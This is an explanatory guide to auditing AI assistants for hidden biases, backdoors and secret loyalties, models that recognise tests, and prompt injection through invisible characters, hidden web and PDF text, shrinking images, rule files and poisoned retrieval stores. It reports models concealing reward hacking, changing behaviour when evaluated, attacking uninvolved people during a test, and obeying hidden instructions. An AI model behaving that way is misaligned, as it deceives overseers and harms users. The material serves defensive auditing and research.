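CrowdStrike had 250 replies per configuration, so a real difference of this size would reach statistical significance only about 59% of the time. The observed difference was significant. If the Tibet configuration had been the only one tested, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time.

But CrowdStrike tested 121 configurations. Even if none of the added words mattered, we would expect about six comparisons to reach the 5% level by chance. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.04%. The p-value for the Tibet result is well above that, and a test designed to meet the threshold would need about 1,000 prompts per condition. CrowdStrike describes several of its differences as statistically significant but doesn't mention a correction.

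Lawfare, a publication on law and security, suspected cherry-picking because CrowdStrike reported the rate for one very specific scenario but not the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. The complaint is fair, though the missing figures could also strengthen CrowdStrike's case. If ten different configurations that mentioned Tibet all produced less secure code, the pooled evidence would cover 2,500 replies instead of 250 and be far more convincing. An auditor should publish the rate for every condition tested.

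CrowdStrike's 250 replies also provide less evidence than replies to 250 different tasks would, because results tend to cluster by task, as they did in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The analysis should therefore compare each task with its counterpart.

Working in two rounds keeps the cost down. If the help desk has 50 candidate conditions and wants to detect a difference as large as CrowdStrike's, meeting the corrected threshold in a single round would take about 900 prompts per condition, or 45,000 in total. With 410 prompts per condition at the ordinary 5% level, it would need about 20,500 and could expect two or three false alarms. It could then retest the five most suspicious conditions with about 610 new prompts each at a 1% level. That saves nearly half the work, although a real difference of this size would pass both rounds only 64% of the time. (All of these figures exclude the matched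 controls.)

Detecting a crude backdoor takes far fewer prompts. If a phrase produces the payload nine times out of ten and the payload otherwise never appears, ten prompts are plenty. The large numbers of prompts are needed for a bias that only changes how often an output appears.

### Rival explanations for the insecure code

Even if the difference is real, Tibet may not be the cause. The words "industrial control system" could make a model write in an older, less secure style, whatever the location. To test this, an auditor would compare the Tibet prompt with prompts that place the same control system in several other regions.

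The judge's mistakes could also explain the difference. Mistakes that were equally common in both groups would only shrink a true difference of 10 points to about 8. But code written for a Tibetan client may mention Tibet in its comments, and if that word affects the judge's scores, it could create a difference where none exists. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it removed such words before scoring.

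CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests the behaviour was an accident. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. That association could then have affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment, and it resembles Anthropic's finding that a model trained on wrong maths answers became malicious on other subjects. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to decide between the explanations. As with Grok 4, more prompts wouldn't show which is correct, but training records or a checkpoint from before the political training might.

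DeepSeek trained a smaller Llama model on R1's replies, and that model often showed even stronger biases. A company that generates synthetic tickets with a teacher model should therefore run its matched prompts on both the teacher and its own assistant.

### Blind auditing games

To use matched prompts, an auditor must already suspect a particular trigger, and CrowdStrike's suspicion was easy to form. Auditing games measure how well auditors perform without such a suspicion. One team gives a model a hidden behaviour, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

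Marks and colleagues ran Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, in which auditors with different levels of access looked for a model's hidden objective. The objective was reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the grader, and the model had been trained to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Lamerton and Roger note that sparse autoencoders could recover it, while direct questioning never did under realistic conditions.

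People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 test models for it to audit. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, or praising the work of Anthropic's researchers but nobody else's. Asking the models directly rarely reveals these behaviours.

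The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and write its standing instructions, and most sets added one of these tools:

- Prefilling: The auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. At the help desk, the opening might be "The laptop maker I prefer is".
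- User-turn sampling: The model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. What it writes often resembles the users in its training data. Microsoft's scanner gets its memorised text in a similar way.
- Text completion: The model continues a plain text with no conversation format, such as the beginning of an article about itself.
- Petri: This open-source auditing agent from Anthropic turns short written instructions into long test conversations, plays the user, and scores the transcripts for worrying behaviour.

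| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty (needs the weights) | 22.3% |

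The three best tools did no better than ordinary chat until a second model wrote varied prompts for them. On its own, the auditing agent used the tools badly. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and when it used prefilling, it often chose openings that the audited model would probably have written anyway. A human auditor can easily make the same mistake, so it helps to prepare a few hundred varied openings before starting.

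Some tools hindered the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent then wasted effort on those. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked about a third as many questions of their own. But Petri helped with behaviours that take several turns to appear. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri, the agent identified models that give in to users who are wrong, compared with 17 without it. Petri's standard instructions mostly describe high-stakes sabotage, so the help desk would have to write its own about printers, passwords and buying laptops.

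The result most relevant to triggers came from user-turn sampling, in which the auditing tool makes the model write users' messages. One model praised only Anthropic's researchers, and the agent rarely identified this behaviour by chatting with the model. When sampled this way, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then ran a matched test, comparing how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version. User-turn sampling is therefore a good source of candidates for step 1.

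The scores depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The help desk's 50,000 tickets are also example conversations, so the easiest group's scores would be a poor guide to its own audit's chances of success.

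These success rates also overstate how useful the agent would be in a real audit, where an auditor with ten guesses has no answer key to show which one is right. And because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, the scores don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

### Audits for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger's test models were harder still, since no prepared question exposed the loyalty until the tester knew the politician's name. After that, direct questioning worked best, revealing the loyalty in 7% to 17% of replies from the four main models. Plain text completion revealed it in up to 13% of replies, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation did so in up to 10%. Prefilling the reply almost never worked. In three further models, whose training data contained a smaller share of planted conversations, no technique revealed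 the loyalty in more than one reply in 30.

Each percentage is based on only 30 replies, so a true rate of 5% could easily give a result of zero, and even a true rate of nearly 10% would do so about one time in 20.

Petri did no better when Lamerton and Roger ran 20 conversations for each model at each level of knowledge. The trained models scored close to the untrained ones unless Petri's instructions included both the politician's name and the condition that activates the loyalty.

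In prepared conversations that met the condition and involved the right politician, the three main models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time, compared with at most 1% when another politician had the same role. An auditor who happened to test both versions would have seen the difference within ten conversations, so nearly all of the difficulty is in guessing the right combination of name and circumstances.

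Swapping names also protects against false accusations, since even clean models can produce replies that look loyal. When the auditors knew everything, their prepared questions drew loyal behaviour in 18% of replies about the right politician and 4% to 8% of replies about four others. The other four gave the auditors a baseline for judging how much of the 18% was due to the loyalty. When Petri was given the politician's name but not the condition, swapping the name made no meaningful difference.

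An auditor who knows neither the beneficiary nor the condition can test every combination, but the number of conversations grows quickly. With 50 possible beneficiaries, 20 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, the audit takes 20,000 conversations, and as many again on a clean model for comparison. The help desk audit, with three laptop makers and ten situations in which an employee might ask for a recommendation, takes 600 conversations, which an automated agent could probably finish overnight.

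The AI monitor that read samples of the training data did better than any of these techniques. When 12.5% of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations it rated most worrying were planted. When about 3% was planted, one of the three it rated most worrying was. A single planted conversation is enough to start an investigation, and the auditor can learn from it which name to test.

Grok 4 has consulted Elon Musk's views on some political questions. A final answer can read as balanced even if the model looked up one person's opinion first, so an auditor should save the searches and other tool calls along with the replies, and count how often each person or company comes up in them. The help desk's assistant might similarly check one maker's website whenever someone asks which laptop to buy.

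### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, an assumption that has become harder to defend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, in 96% of runs in one pre-release test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

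Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. The reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a note that a test scenario was probably fictional. Anyone who repeats CrowdStrike's experiment on that model will have to allow for the possibility that it recognises the test.

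Evidence is mixed on whether noticing a test changes what a model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), describes what amounts to a matched-prompt experiment. The task offered an easy way to cheat, and one version of the prompt began with a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author did this work in a couple of days on one environment and calls it very tentative.

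OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a different pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the test was meant to measure shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. All six models studied also did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so a test can make a model look worse than it is. These findings may be compatible with peralice's, since the line in that experiment also revealed that behaviour was being measured.

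Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and found that awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't adjust the audit's results to account for it.

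Matched prompts offer some protection against a model that recognises tests, because both versions usually look equally like a test. A difference between the model's responses to them is still evidence that the condition matters, unless the condition itself makes the prompt look artificial. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence that the condition doesn't matter. If a model suppressed the extra insecure code in half of its trials, CrowdStrike's gap of 8.2 points would shrink to 4.1, and an auditor would need about 1,550 prompts per condition instead of 410 to detect it. If the model suppressed it in every trial, the auditor could not detect it with any number of prompts.

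Outside testers have already run into this limit. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found no egregious misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card Ivanov quotes. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. An auditor who gets a clean result from such a model should report it with a similar caveat.

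Searching the model's written reasoning for words such as "test" isn't enough. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how researchers who examined the internals of Anthropic's Mythos found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to a model's internals, partly so that they can steer its internal activity during tests.

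Bad behaviour in a test still counts against a model. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. An auditor who discarded every conversation in which the model mentioned a test would have missed these cases. The researchers recommend treating unwanted behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

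The other remedy is to make tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool on top of Petri that simulates realistic deployments. OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model to see how it would respond. *Predicting LLM safety before release* reports that, for types of behaviour whose rate later changed by at least half, these replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation.

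Outside evaluators generally can't test with real conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges, because those conversations are private. The help desk can, since it has a year of its own logs. It could take 410 questions from them about choosing or repairing a laptop and change only the maker's name, leaving typing errors and half-finished sentences as they are. The tools should return the same results as in the original conversation but not be able to reset anyone's password.

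## Finding run-time content that people cannot see

The help desk's logs also record what the assistant read while it worked, and some of that text may never have appeared on anyone's screen. A person who opens a help page sees what the browser displays, but the assistant gets text that a program extracted from the same file, which can include invisible characters, developers' comments and white text on a white background. An input sanitisation audit compares the exact text or pixels that the model receives with what a person sees, and looks for the reason for each difference.

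Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet servers for typical injection phrases. They confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems, about 87% of them invisible to visitors. Many were defensive, including roughly 4,000 meant to stop AI systems from reusing content and 3,000 meant to make bots reveal themselves. The true number is certainly higher, because a search for known English phrases misses other languages, new wordings and text inside images.

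Most hidden text is harmless, though. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined the introductory pages of two million projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found hidden text in 5.1% of them. After removing duplicates and very short pieces, the researchers had a language model judge the remaining 127,995 snippets, and it marked only 1,528 as able to steer an AI agent. A detector that flagged all hidden text would therefore have been wrong almost 99% of the time.

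### Invisible characters and look-alike letters

Computers store text as code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. Some code points have no visible form. A zero-width space marks a place where a line may break, and joiners and non-joiners control whether neighbouring letters connect. Tag characters correspond to the letters on a keyboard, but their main use today is in a few flag emoji. Direction marks help mix Arabic or Hebrew with English, and can make a line appear on screen in a different order from the one the model reads.

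To detect these characters, the auditor lists every code point in the text with its Unicode category. Most of these characters are in the "format" category, but the list should cover all categories because a few invisible characters, such as those that choose between two versions of a symbol, are in others. Checking the text on screen can miss them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. It found 130 that were invisible in all three, but warns that other programs may display some of them.

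Look-alike letters are visible but are different characters from the ones they resemble. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look identical, yet a keyword filter treats them as unrelated. Unicode normalisation, which converts variant forms of a character to a standard one, turns an extra-wide "A" into an ordinary "A" but does not change the Cyrillic letter. The auditor therefore needs a table of look-alike pairs and can also flag any word that mixes alphabets.

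Such mix-ups also happen by accident. Arabic and Persian have separate code points for the letter "k", and the two characters can look the same. *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026) describes a collection of Dari texts in which this kind of mismatch made a keyword search find no mentions of school closures, although 442 narratives mentioned them.

### Hidden text in pages and files

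Web pages have many more hiding places. The table shows how many injections Khodayari and colleagues found in some of them. The four rows on styling overlap because a single injection often combines several methods.

| Hiding place | Injections | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Headers, the technical data a server sends before the page | 7,887 | Check whether the assistant's software passes headers to the model |
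| Text in nearly the same colour as its background | 2,397 | Calculate the contrast between the two |
| Data meant for search engines | 1,996 | Compare the page's source with the rendered page |
| Text underneath another element | 1,860 | Check which element is on top at that point |
| Text outside the visible window | 1,802 | Compare its position with the edges of the window |
| Extremely small text | 1,358 | Check the font size |
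| Comments in the page's source | 675 | List all comments |

Each of these signs also occurs on legitimate pages. Pale grey text is a common design choice. The lower half of a long page starts outside the window, so the auditor should scroll to the end before comparing positions. Alternative text, which describes an image for screen reader users, is normally invisible to everyone else. The auditor should read it, along with the title, author and comment fields of attached files, to check whether each describes its image or file.

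PDFs can contain text beyond the edge of the page, on a layer that is switched off, or in a font that draws different letters from the ones stored in the file. Skill files, which give an agent instructions for particular tasks, can hide text in comments. *When Skills Lie* (2026) points out that a person viewing the formatted file does not see the comments, but the agent does because it reads the raw text.

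### Images that change when they shrink

Software often shrinks a large image before passing it to a model, and shrinking blends neighbouring pixels. A picture can therefore look like a textured pattern at full size but contain readable words once shrunk. The security firm Trail of Bits used this effect to extract user data from Google's Gemini command-line tool and other products (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, 2025). SecurityWeek notes that people using a command line may never see the smaller image.

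The effect depends heavily on how much the image shrinks. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tested 300 images on four commercial models. On average, the models missed the hidden text at 512 pixels across but read it at 64 pixels in 58.75% of cases, compared with 5.6% at 336 pixels. Models that read the text usually didn't obey it. Two web agents took a relevant action in about 4% of trials, compared with about 2% in the baseline.

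To detect such images, the researchers had a model read the text in the full-size image and in nine smaller versions, and rejected the image if words appeared consistently in the smaller versions but not in the full-size one. This caught 28 of 70 doctored images and rejected none of 70 clean ones, although the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 4%. Blurring or recompressing the images made no real difference.

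Detection catches only 40% of cases, so prevention is the better choice. According to CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data*, Trail of Bits recommends limiting upload size so that the software doesn't need to shrink images. If it must shrink them, it should show users the processed image.

### Comparing the two versions

The help desk's auditor can check all of these places with one procedure:

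1. Capture the input after all processing, at the moment the software sends it to the model. Keep the original file as well.
2. List the code points in the captured text by category, and note any that don't suit the language or file type.
3. Render the original page or document as an image, and read the image back with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of text into text.
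4. Compare the captured text with the OCR text, and the original images with the ones the model received.
5. Flag each difference, with its location and the name of the account that last edited the file.

The auditor needs both the raw input and the cleaned copy because cleaning can destroy evidence. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the normalised text and logging every character that the software drops or changes. If the model's provider resizes images on its own servers, the auditor can't capture the result, so the company should send images that are already small enough not to be resized.

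Suppose the printer page contains the line "Restart the printer and wait one minute." An employee sees 40 characters, but the captured input has 180.

| Type of code point | On screen | In the captured input |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 33 | 33 |
| Spaces | 6 | 6 |
| Punctuation | 1 | 1 |
| Format characters (all tags) | 0 | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 180 |

A viewer that displays tag characters as ordinary letters shows that the other 140 characters are a request to end the answer with a smiley. The auditor then looks up who edited the page and searches the other pages and the assistant's memories for the same characters. If the stored page had 180 characters but the captured input had only 40, some component must have removed the rest, and the auditor should find out which one. Comparing lengths isn't enough, because replacing one letter with a Cyrillic look-alike leaves the total at 40.

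*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) automates the comparison for PDFs and web pages. It looks for passages that resemble instructions to an AI, then renders only those passages and reads them back with OCR. Because OCR can read some near-white text that people can't, it blurs low-contrast areas before this step. It found the hidden instructions in all 26 test documents and in all 113 real ones, including 65 CVs. On 3,257 papers accepted by the ICML conference, it raised three alarms, all false.

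Those results are good, but the detection rate probably overstates how well the program works. Murray found most of the real documents by searching the web for phrases like those on the program's own list, so documents with unusual wording had little chance of being in the test. The conference's organisers had also reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, yet the program found none. Either the authors had removed them by then or the program missed them.

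The program took about 44 seconds per real document, so checking a help site with 1,000 pages might take 12 hours. After that, the company would need to check only new and edited pages.

### Academic papers and rule files

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) describes 18 papers, identified on the preprint site arXiv in July 2025, that hid instructions for AI reviewers in white or microscopic text. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three specified which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin considers 18 a lower bound, because authors could include such text in the version for reviewers and delete it before publication.

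Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this because all the instructions favoured the authors, whereas a real trap could have asked for something neutral. It is unclear how well the instructions worked. In Lin's test, they made no difference when the user asked the model for critical comments.

Hidden characters in rule files can do more damage, because coding agents treat these files as standing instructions for a project. A rule file affects every later session and is often included when someone copies the project. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a harmless-looking rule file contained invisible instructions to add an outside script to web pages. SC Media reports that both coding assistants added the script and neither mentioned it.

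Cursor's makers replied that the risk was the users' responsibility. GitHub initially took a similar position, but on 1 May 2025 it announced a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text (GitHub, 2025). GitHub advises users to open such files in an editor that displays the hidden characters and check whether those characters are necessary.

### How often models obey invisible text

Experiments suggest that models seldom obey hidden text without help decoding it. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid instructions in trivia questions using two kinds of invisible characters and tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models, which newer versions have since replaced. Without tools or hints, no model obeyed more than 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code but no hints, the rates were between 0% and 11%. With the tool and standing instructions that explained the hidden characters, the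 most susceptible models obeyed in 98% to 100% of trials, usually after writing a short program to decode the text.

Someone who can edit only a help page can't add hints to the operator's instructions, so the lower figures are more relevant to the help desk. These figures don't contradict the demonstration with rule files, since a coding agent has good reason to follow a file whose purpose is to give it instructions. An auditor should still treat any agent that can run code as a higher risk.

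The format in which a model receives a web page affects how often it follows instructions hidden there. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages with real injections. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials when they received plain text and 1.1% when they received the page's full source. Plain text lacks the markup that shows a sentence was hidden. Small models did worst, following the injection in 8% of plain-text trials. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

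It makes more sense to search the original page for hidden text and then send the model a clean extract than to send it everything. When the input also included the server's headers, the models followed only 0.2% of injections, but they failed to give a usable answer in 25.8% of trials, mainly because the input was too long.

A search for hidden commands alone would miss hidden factual claims, which can also steer a model. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, gave 13 models search results that promoted a particular product or service. Hidden instructions led to a recommendation in 0.3% of cases (two of 572). Hidden text written as a factual claim did so in 2.4% of cases overall and 18.2% for the most vulnerable model.

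### Removing or flagging

The simplest sanitiser deletes every invisible character and converts every look-alike, but this damages ordinary text. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) explains that standard Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner in common words, such as the one for "I go". Hindi and other Indian languages use joiners too. The software for cleaning scanned books described in *Institutional Books* (2026) therefore removes zero-width spaces but keeps joiners and non-joiners. Deleting joiners can also split a family emoji into separate people.

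Flagging every invisible character isn't practical either. In the Dari collection, 38% of responses contained a non-joiner, so a help desk with Dari-speaking staff would get too many false alarms to handle.

Normalisation carries similar risks. Its stronger form turns "x²" into "x2", which could change a formula or source code. Converting look-alikes can ruin a Russian name by replacing some of its letters with Latin ones. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) measured this trade-off for software that detects AI-written text. After the researchers removed zero-width characters and applied a table of 47 look-alike pairs, 97% of the documents with planted zero-width characters matched the originals exactly. The table reversed 61.8% of planted look-alikes. Unicode's full list reversed 98%, but it caused four of nine detectors to mislabel more human writing as AI-written. The short table caused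 no such increase.

The best policy depends on the character and where it occurs. The help desk could delete tag characters outside flag emoji, because its pages have no other use for them. It could keep joiners in scripts and emoji that need them, and flag any that appear between English letters. For source code and rule files, it should display invisible characters as visible codes and have a person decide whether to remove them, since a silent change could break a program. The sanitiser should log whatever it removes, because an attempted attack is worth investigating even if it failed.

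### Testing the sanitiser

A company can find out what its sanitiser misses by planting harmless markers. The auditor copies real help pages, emails, PDFs and screenshots, and hides a unique nonsense word in one place in each copy. The auditor then searches for each word after every stage of processing to see how far it got. Some sanitisers react only to text that resembles an instruction, so the auditor should also plant harmless requests, such as a request for a smiley. The test should use a separate copy of the system so that no marker ends up in a real memory.

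An invented result for 20 requests in each place might look like this:

| Hiding place | Removed during text extraction | Flagged by the sanitiser | Reached the model unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters in a help page | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Comment in a help page | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White text in a PDF | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| Alternative text in an email | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Screenshot that changes when it shrinks | 0 | 8 | 12 |

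Reporting only the overall figure, 46% unflagged, would hide the fact that alternative text gets through every time. The comments never reached the sanitiser, so this test does not show whether it would catch them. If the company changes its extraction software, it has to repeat the test. With only 20 trials, even the perfect score in the first row is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14%.

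*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) includes a similar table for a scanner that protects AI payment agents. The scanner handled seven of ten kinds of disguised or unusual text, partly caught one and missed two. The researchers also ran it on 50 clean samples, including Hebrew text, technical documentation and reviews full of emoji. The help desk should also test its sanitiser on its own clean files, since a sanitiser that flags everything would catch every marker.

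Thienpreecha and Subramanian's *CrackedPDFs* (2026) is a good model for testing on a larger scale. They built 9,774 PDFs with hidden instructions, along with clean versions of the same documents. Before using a file, they checked that one of their extraction methods could read the marker in the doctored version and that the clean version didn't contain it. PromptGuard, a ready-made filter that was given only the extracted text, caught 25% of the doctored files. A detector that also examined each PDF's structure missed 2 of 973 doctored files but flagged 4% of the clean ones.

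Another detector, which looked only at words, got a perfect score because it had learned to recognise the markers and stock phrases that the researchers had planted. An auditor should therefore vary the wording and keep the markers out of the sanitiser's rules. The auditor should also separately test hiding methods that are new to the detector. When the researchers withheld one method from the structural detector's training, it ranked the doctored file above the clean version in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

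No sanitiser can remove an instruction written in plain, visible words. If someone edits the help site to tell the assistant to recommend one laptop maker, the employee and the model receive the same text, so comparing the two versions finds no difference. Visible content can also be far more persuasive than hidden commands. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, several visible pages that falsely appeared to agree with one another got the product recommended in 24.8% of cases. A fake authority, backed by pages citing it, succeeded in 37.2%.

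## Auditing retrieval stores, memories and tools

If someone edits the help site to recommend one laptop maker, the assistant can read that page and repeat the recommendation whenever an employee asks about laptops, even months later. It may also have saved the recommendation as a memory, which would remain after the page is corrected. The auditor therefore has to check everything the software loads into later conversations.

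| Store | Who can change it at the help desk | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | Anyone with an editor's account on the help site | Until someone corrects the page and the search index updates |
| Saved memories | The assistant, after reading almost anything | Until someone deletes the entry |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | Until the supplier changes them again |
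| Skill files and their scripts | The skill's author and whoever installs it | Until someone removes or replaces the skill |
| Configuration files | Administrators, and the assistant if it can edit files | Until the next edit, even if the software restarts |
| Standing instructions, or system prompt | Anyone who can release a new version of the software | Until the next release |

The audit has five steps:

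1. Map who can write to each store, including indirectly. An outsider has no account on the help site but can email a file to an employee. If the employee asks the assistant to summarise it, the assistant may save a memory from it.
2. Keep every version of every item, with its date, editor and hash. For the standing instructions, copy the text from the running system, because an administrator's document may be out of date.
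3. Label every passage in the log with its source. The log needs the exact text that reached the model, the page and version it came from, and its position in the search results.
4. Replay suspicious answers, leaving out one passage at a time.
5. Plant harmless markers and see where they turn up.

For step 5, the auditor could add a made-up service code to a printer page in a test copy of the system, then ask 50 questions about that printer. The auditor can use the logs to count how often the search retrieved the page and how often the code appeared in an answer, and to check whether the assistant copied the code into a memory or an outgoing message. The auditor then deletes the page and asks again in a new conversation a week later. If the code still appears, there is a copy in another store.

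Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on agents in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*. They planted unique fake credentials in an agent's workspace and checked nine places where these could leak, including replies, outgoing messages, saved memories and log files.

### The two conditions for a planted passage

The assistant's search software compares the embedding of a question with those of all the stored passages and retrieves the closest passages. To steer an answer, a planted passage must be retrieved and must then change what the model writes. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) bases its method for tracing bad answers on these two conditions.

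The auditor checks the log to see which passages were retrieved for an answer. If the suspect passage isn't among them, it didn't cause that answer directly. If it is, the auditor reruns the question without it to see whether the answer changes. The auditor can also run a few hundred past questions through the search and count how often each passage comes up. A page about docking stations that ranks first for most questions about laptops deserves a careful read.

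The best-known attack of this kind, PoisonedRAG, dates from 2024. Zhang and colleagues repeated its simpler version, adding five planted texts per question to a database of 2.7 million texts, and the system gave the false answer to 96% of the questions. The search retrieved five texts at a time, so the planted ones could take all five places. Later research has made it much easier to find the passage responsible.

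### Replaying an answer at the help desk

Suppose an employee asks which laptop to order, and the assistant recommends one maker without giving a reason. The log shows five retrieved passages. The auditor sends the question 50 times with all five passages, then 50 times with each passage left out in turn.

The other four passages must stay the same, because if the software searched again, it would fill the gap with a new passage that could change the answer. The results in this table are invented.

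| Left out | Answers recommending the maker (of 50) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 | 86% |
| Purchasing policy | 42 | 84% |
| Laptop comparison | 12 | 24% |
| Warranty page | 44 | 88% |
| Docking stations | 41 | 82% |
| Staff FAQ | 29 | 58% |
| Laptop comparison and staff FAQ | 4 | 8% |
| All five passages | 5 | 10% |

With 50 trials per row, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points from the first row could easily be chance. There is no sign that the purchasing policy, the warranty page or the docking-station page matters. The laptop comparison has the largest effect, and the staff FAQ adds to it. When both are removed, the assistant recommends the maker about as often as it does with no passages.

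As with training sources, when two pages make the same claim, removing only one may not change the output. An auditor who finds no single page responsible should therefore remove pages in pairs, or give the model one passage at a time.

The auditor next leaves out one sentence of the laptop comparison at a time. If most of the effect comes from a sentence that calls the maker the company's preferred supplier, someone may have planted it, or the purchasing department may have negotiated a discount and asked for it. The page's version history shows who added the sentence and when. After removing a bad sentence, the auditor should rerun the search in case another page contains a copy.

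### Automated tracing

The method that Zhang and colleagues developed, RAGOrigin, first decides how far down the search results to look. It gives the model the top five texts, then the next five, and so on, and stops when half of these batches no longer produce the bad answer. This catches planted texts that ranked just too low to affect the original answer but would move up once someone deleted the others. The method then scores each text:

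responsibility = (similarity + relevance + influence) / 3

Similarity is how close the text's embedding is to the question's. Relevance is the probability a second language model assigns to the question, given the text. Influence is the probability that model assigns to the bad answer, given the text and the question. The method puts all three scores on the same scale and averages them, then sorts the texts into two groups and labels the higher-scoring group as planted.

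In tests with nine attacks on five datasets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean texts and missed under 1% of planted ones. After the researchers removed the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Tracing an answer took about two seconds on a powerful machine and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

The help desk should expect worse results than the tests showed. On one of the datasets, a filter that flagged almost nothing was still right about 50% to 64% of the texts, so between a third and a half of those texts must have been planted. Every bad answer in the tests also came from a successful attack. The method always sorts texts into two groups, so it would blame some texts even when a bad answer didn't come from an attack. The auditor should first rerun the question without any passages to check that the bad answer depends on them.

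The same group's earlier method, RAGForensics, uses a language model to judge which texts are planted (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025, *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). It found nearly all the texts that caused false answers, but on two datasets it missed 54% to 87% of those designed to make the system refuse to answer. Zhang and colleagues think instructions in the planted texts misled the model. A company takes the same risk when it uses a language model to review its training data.

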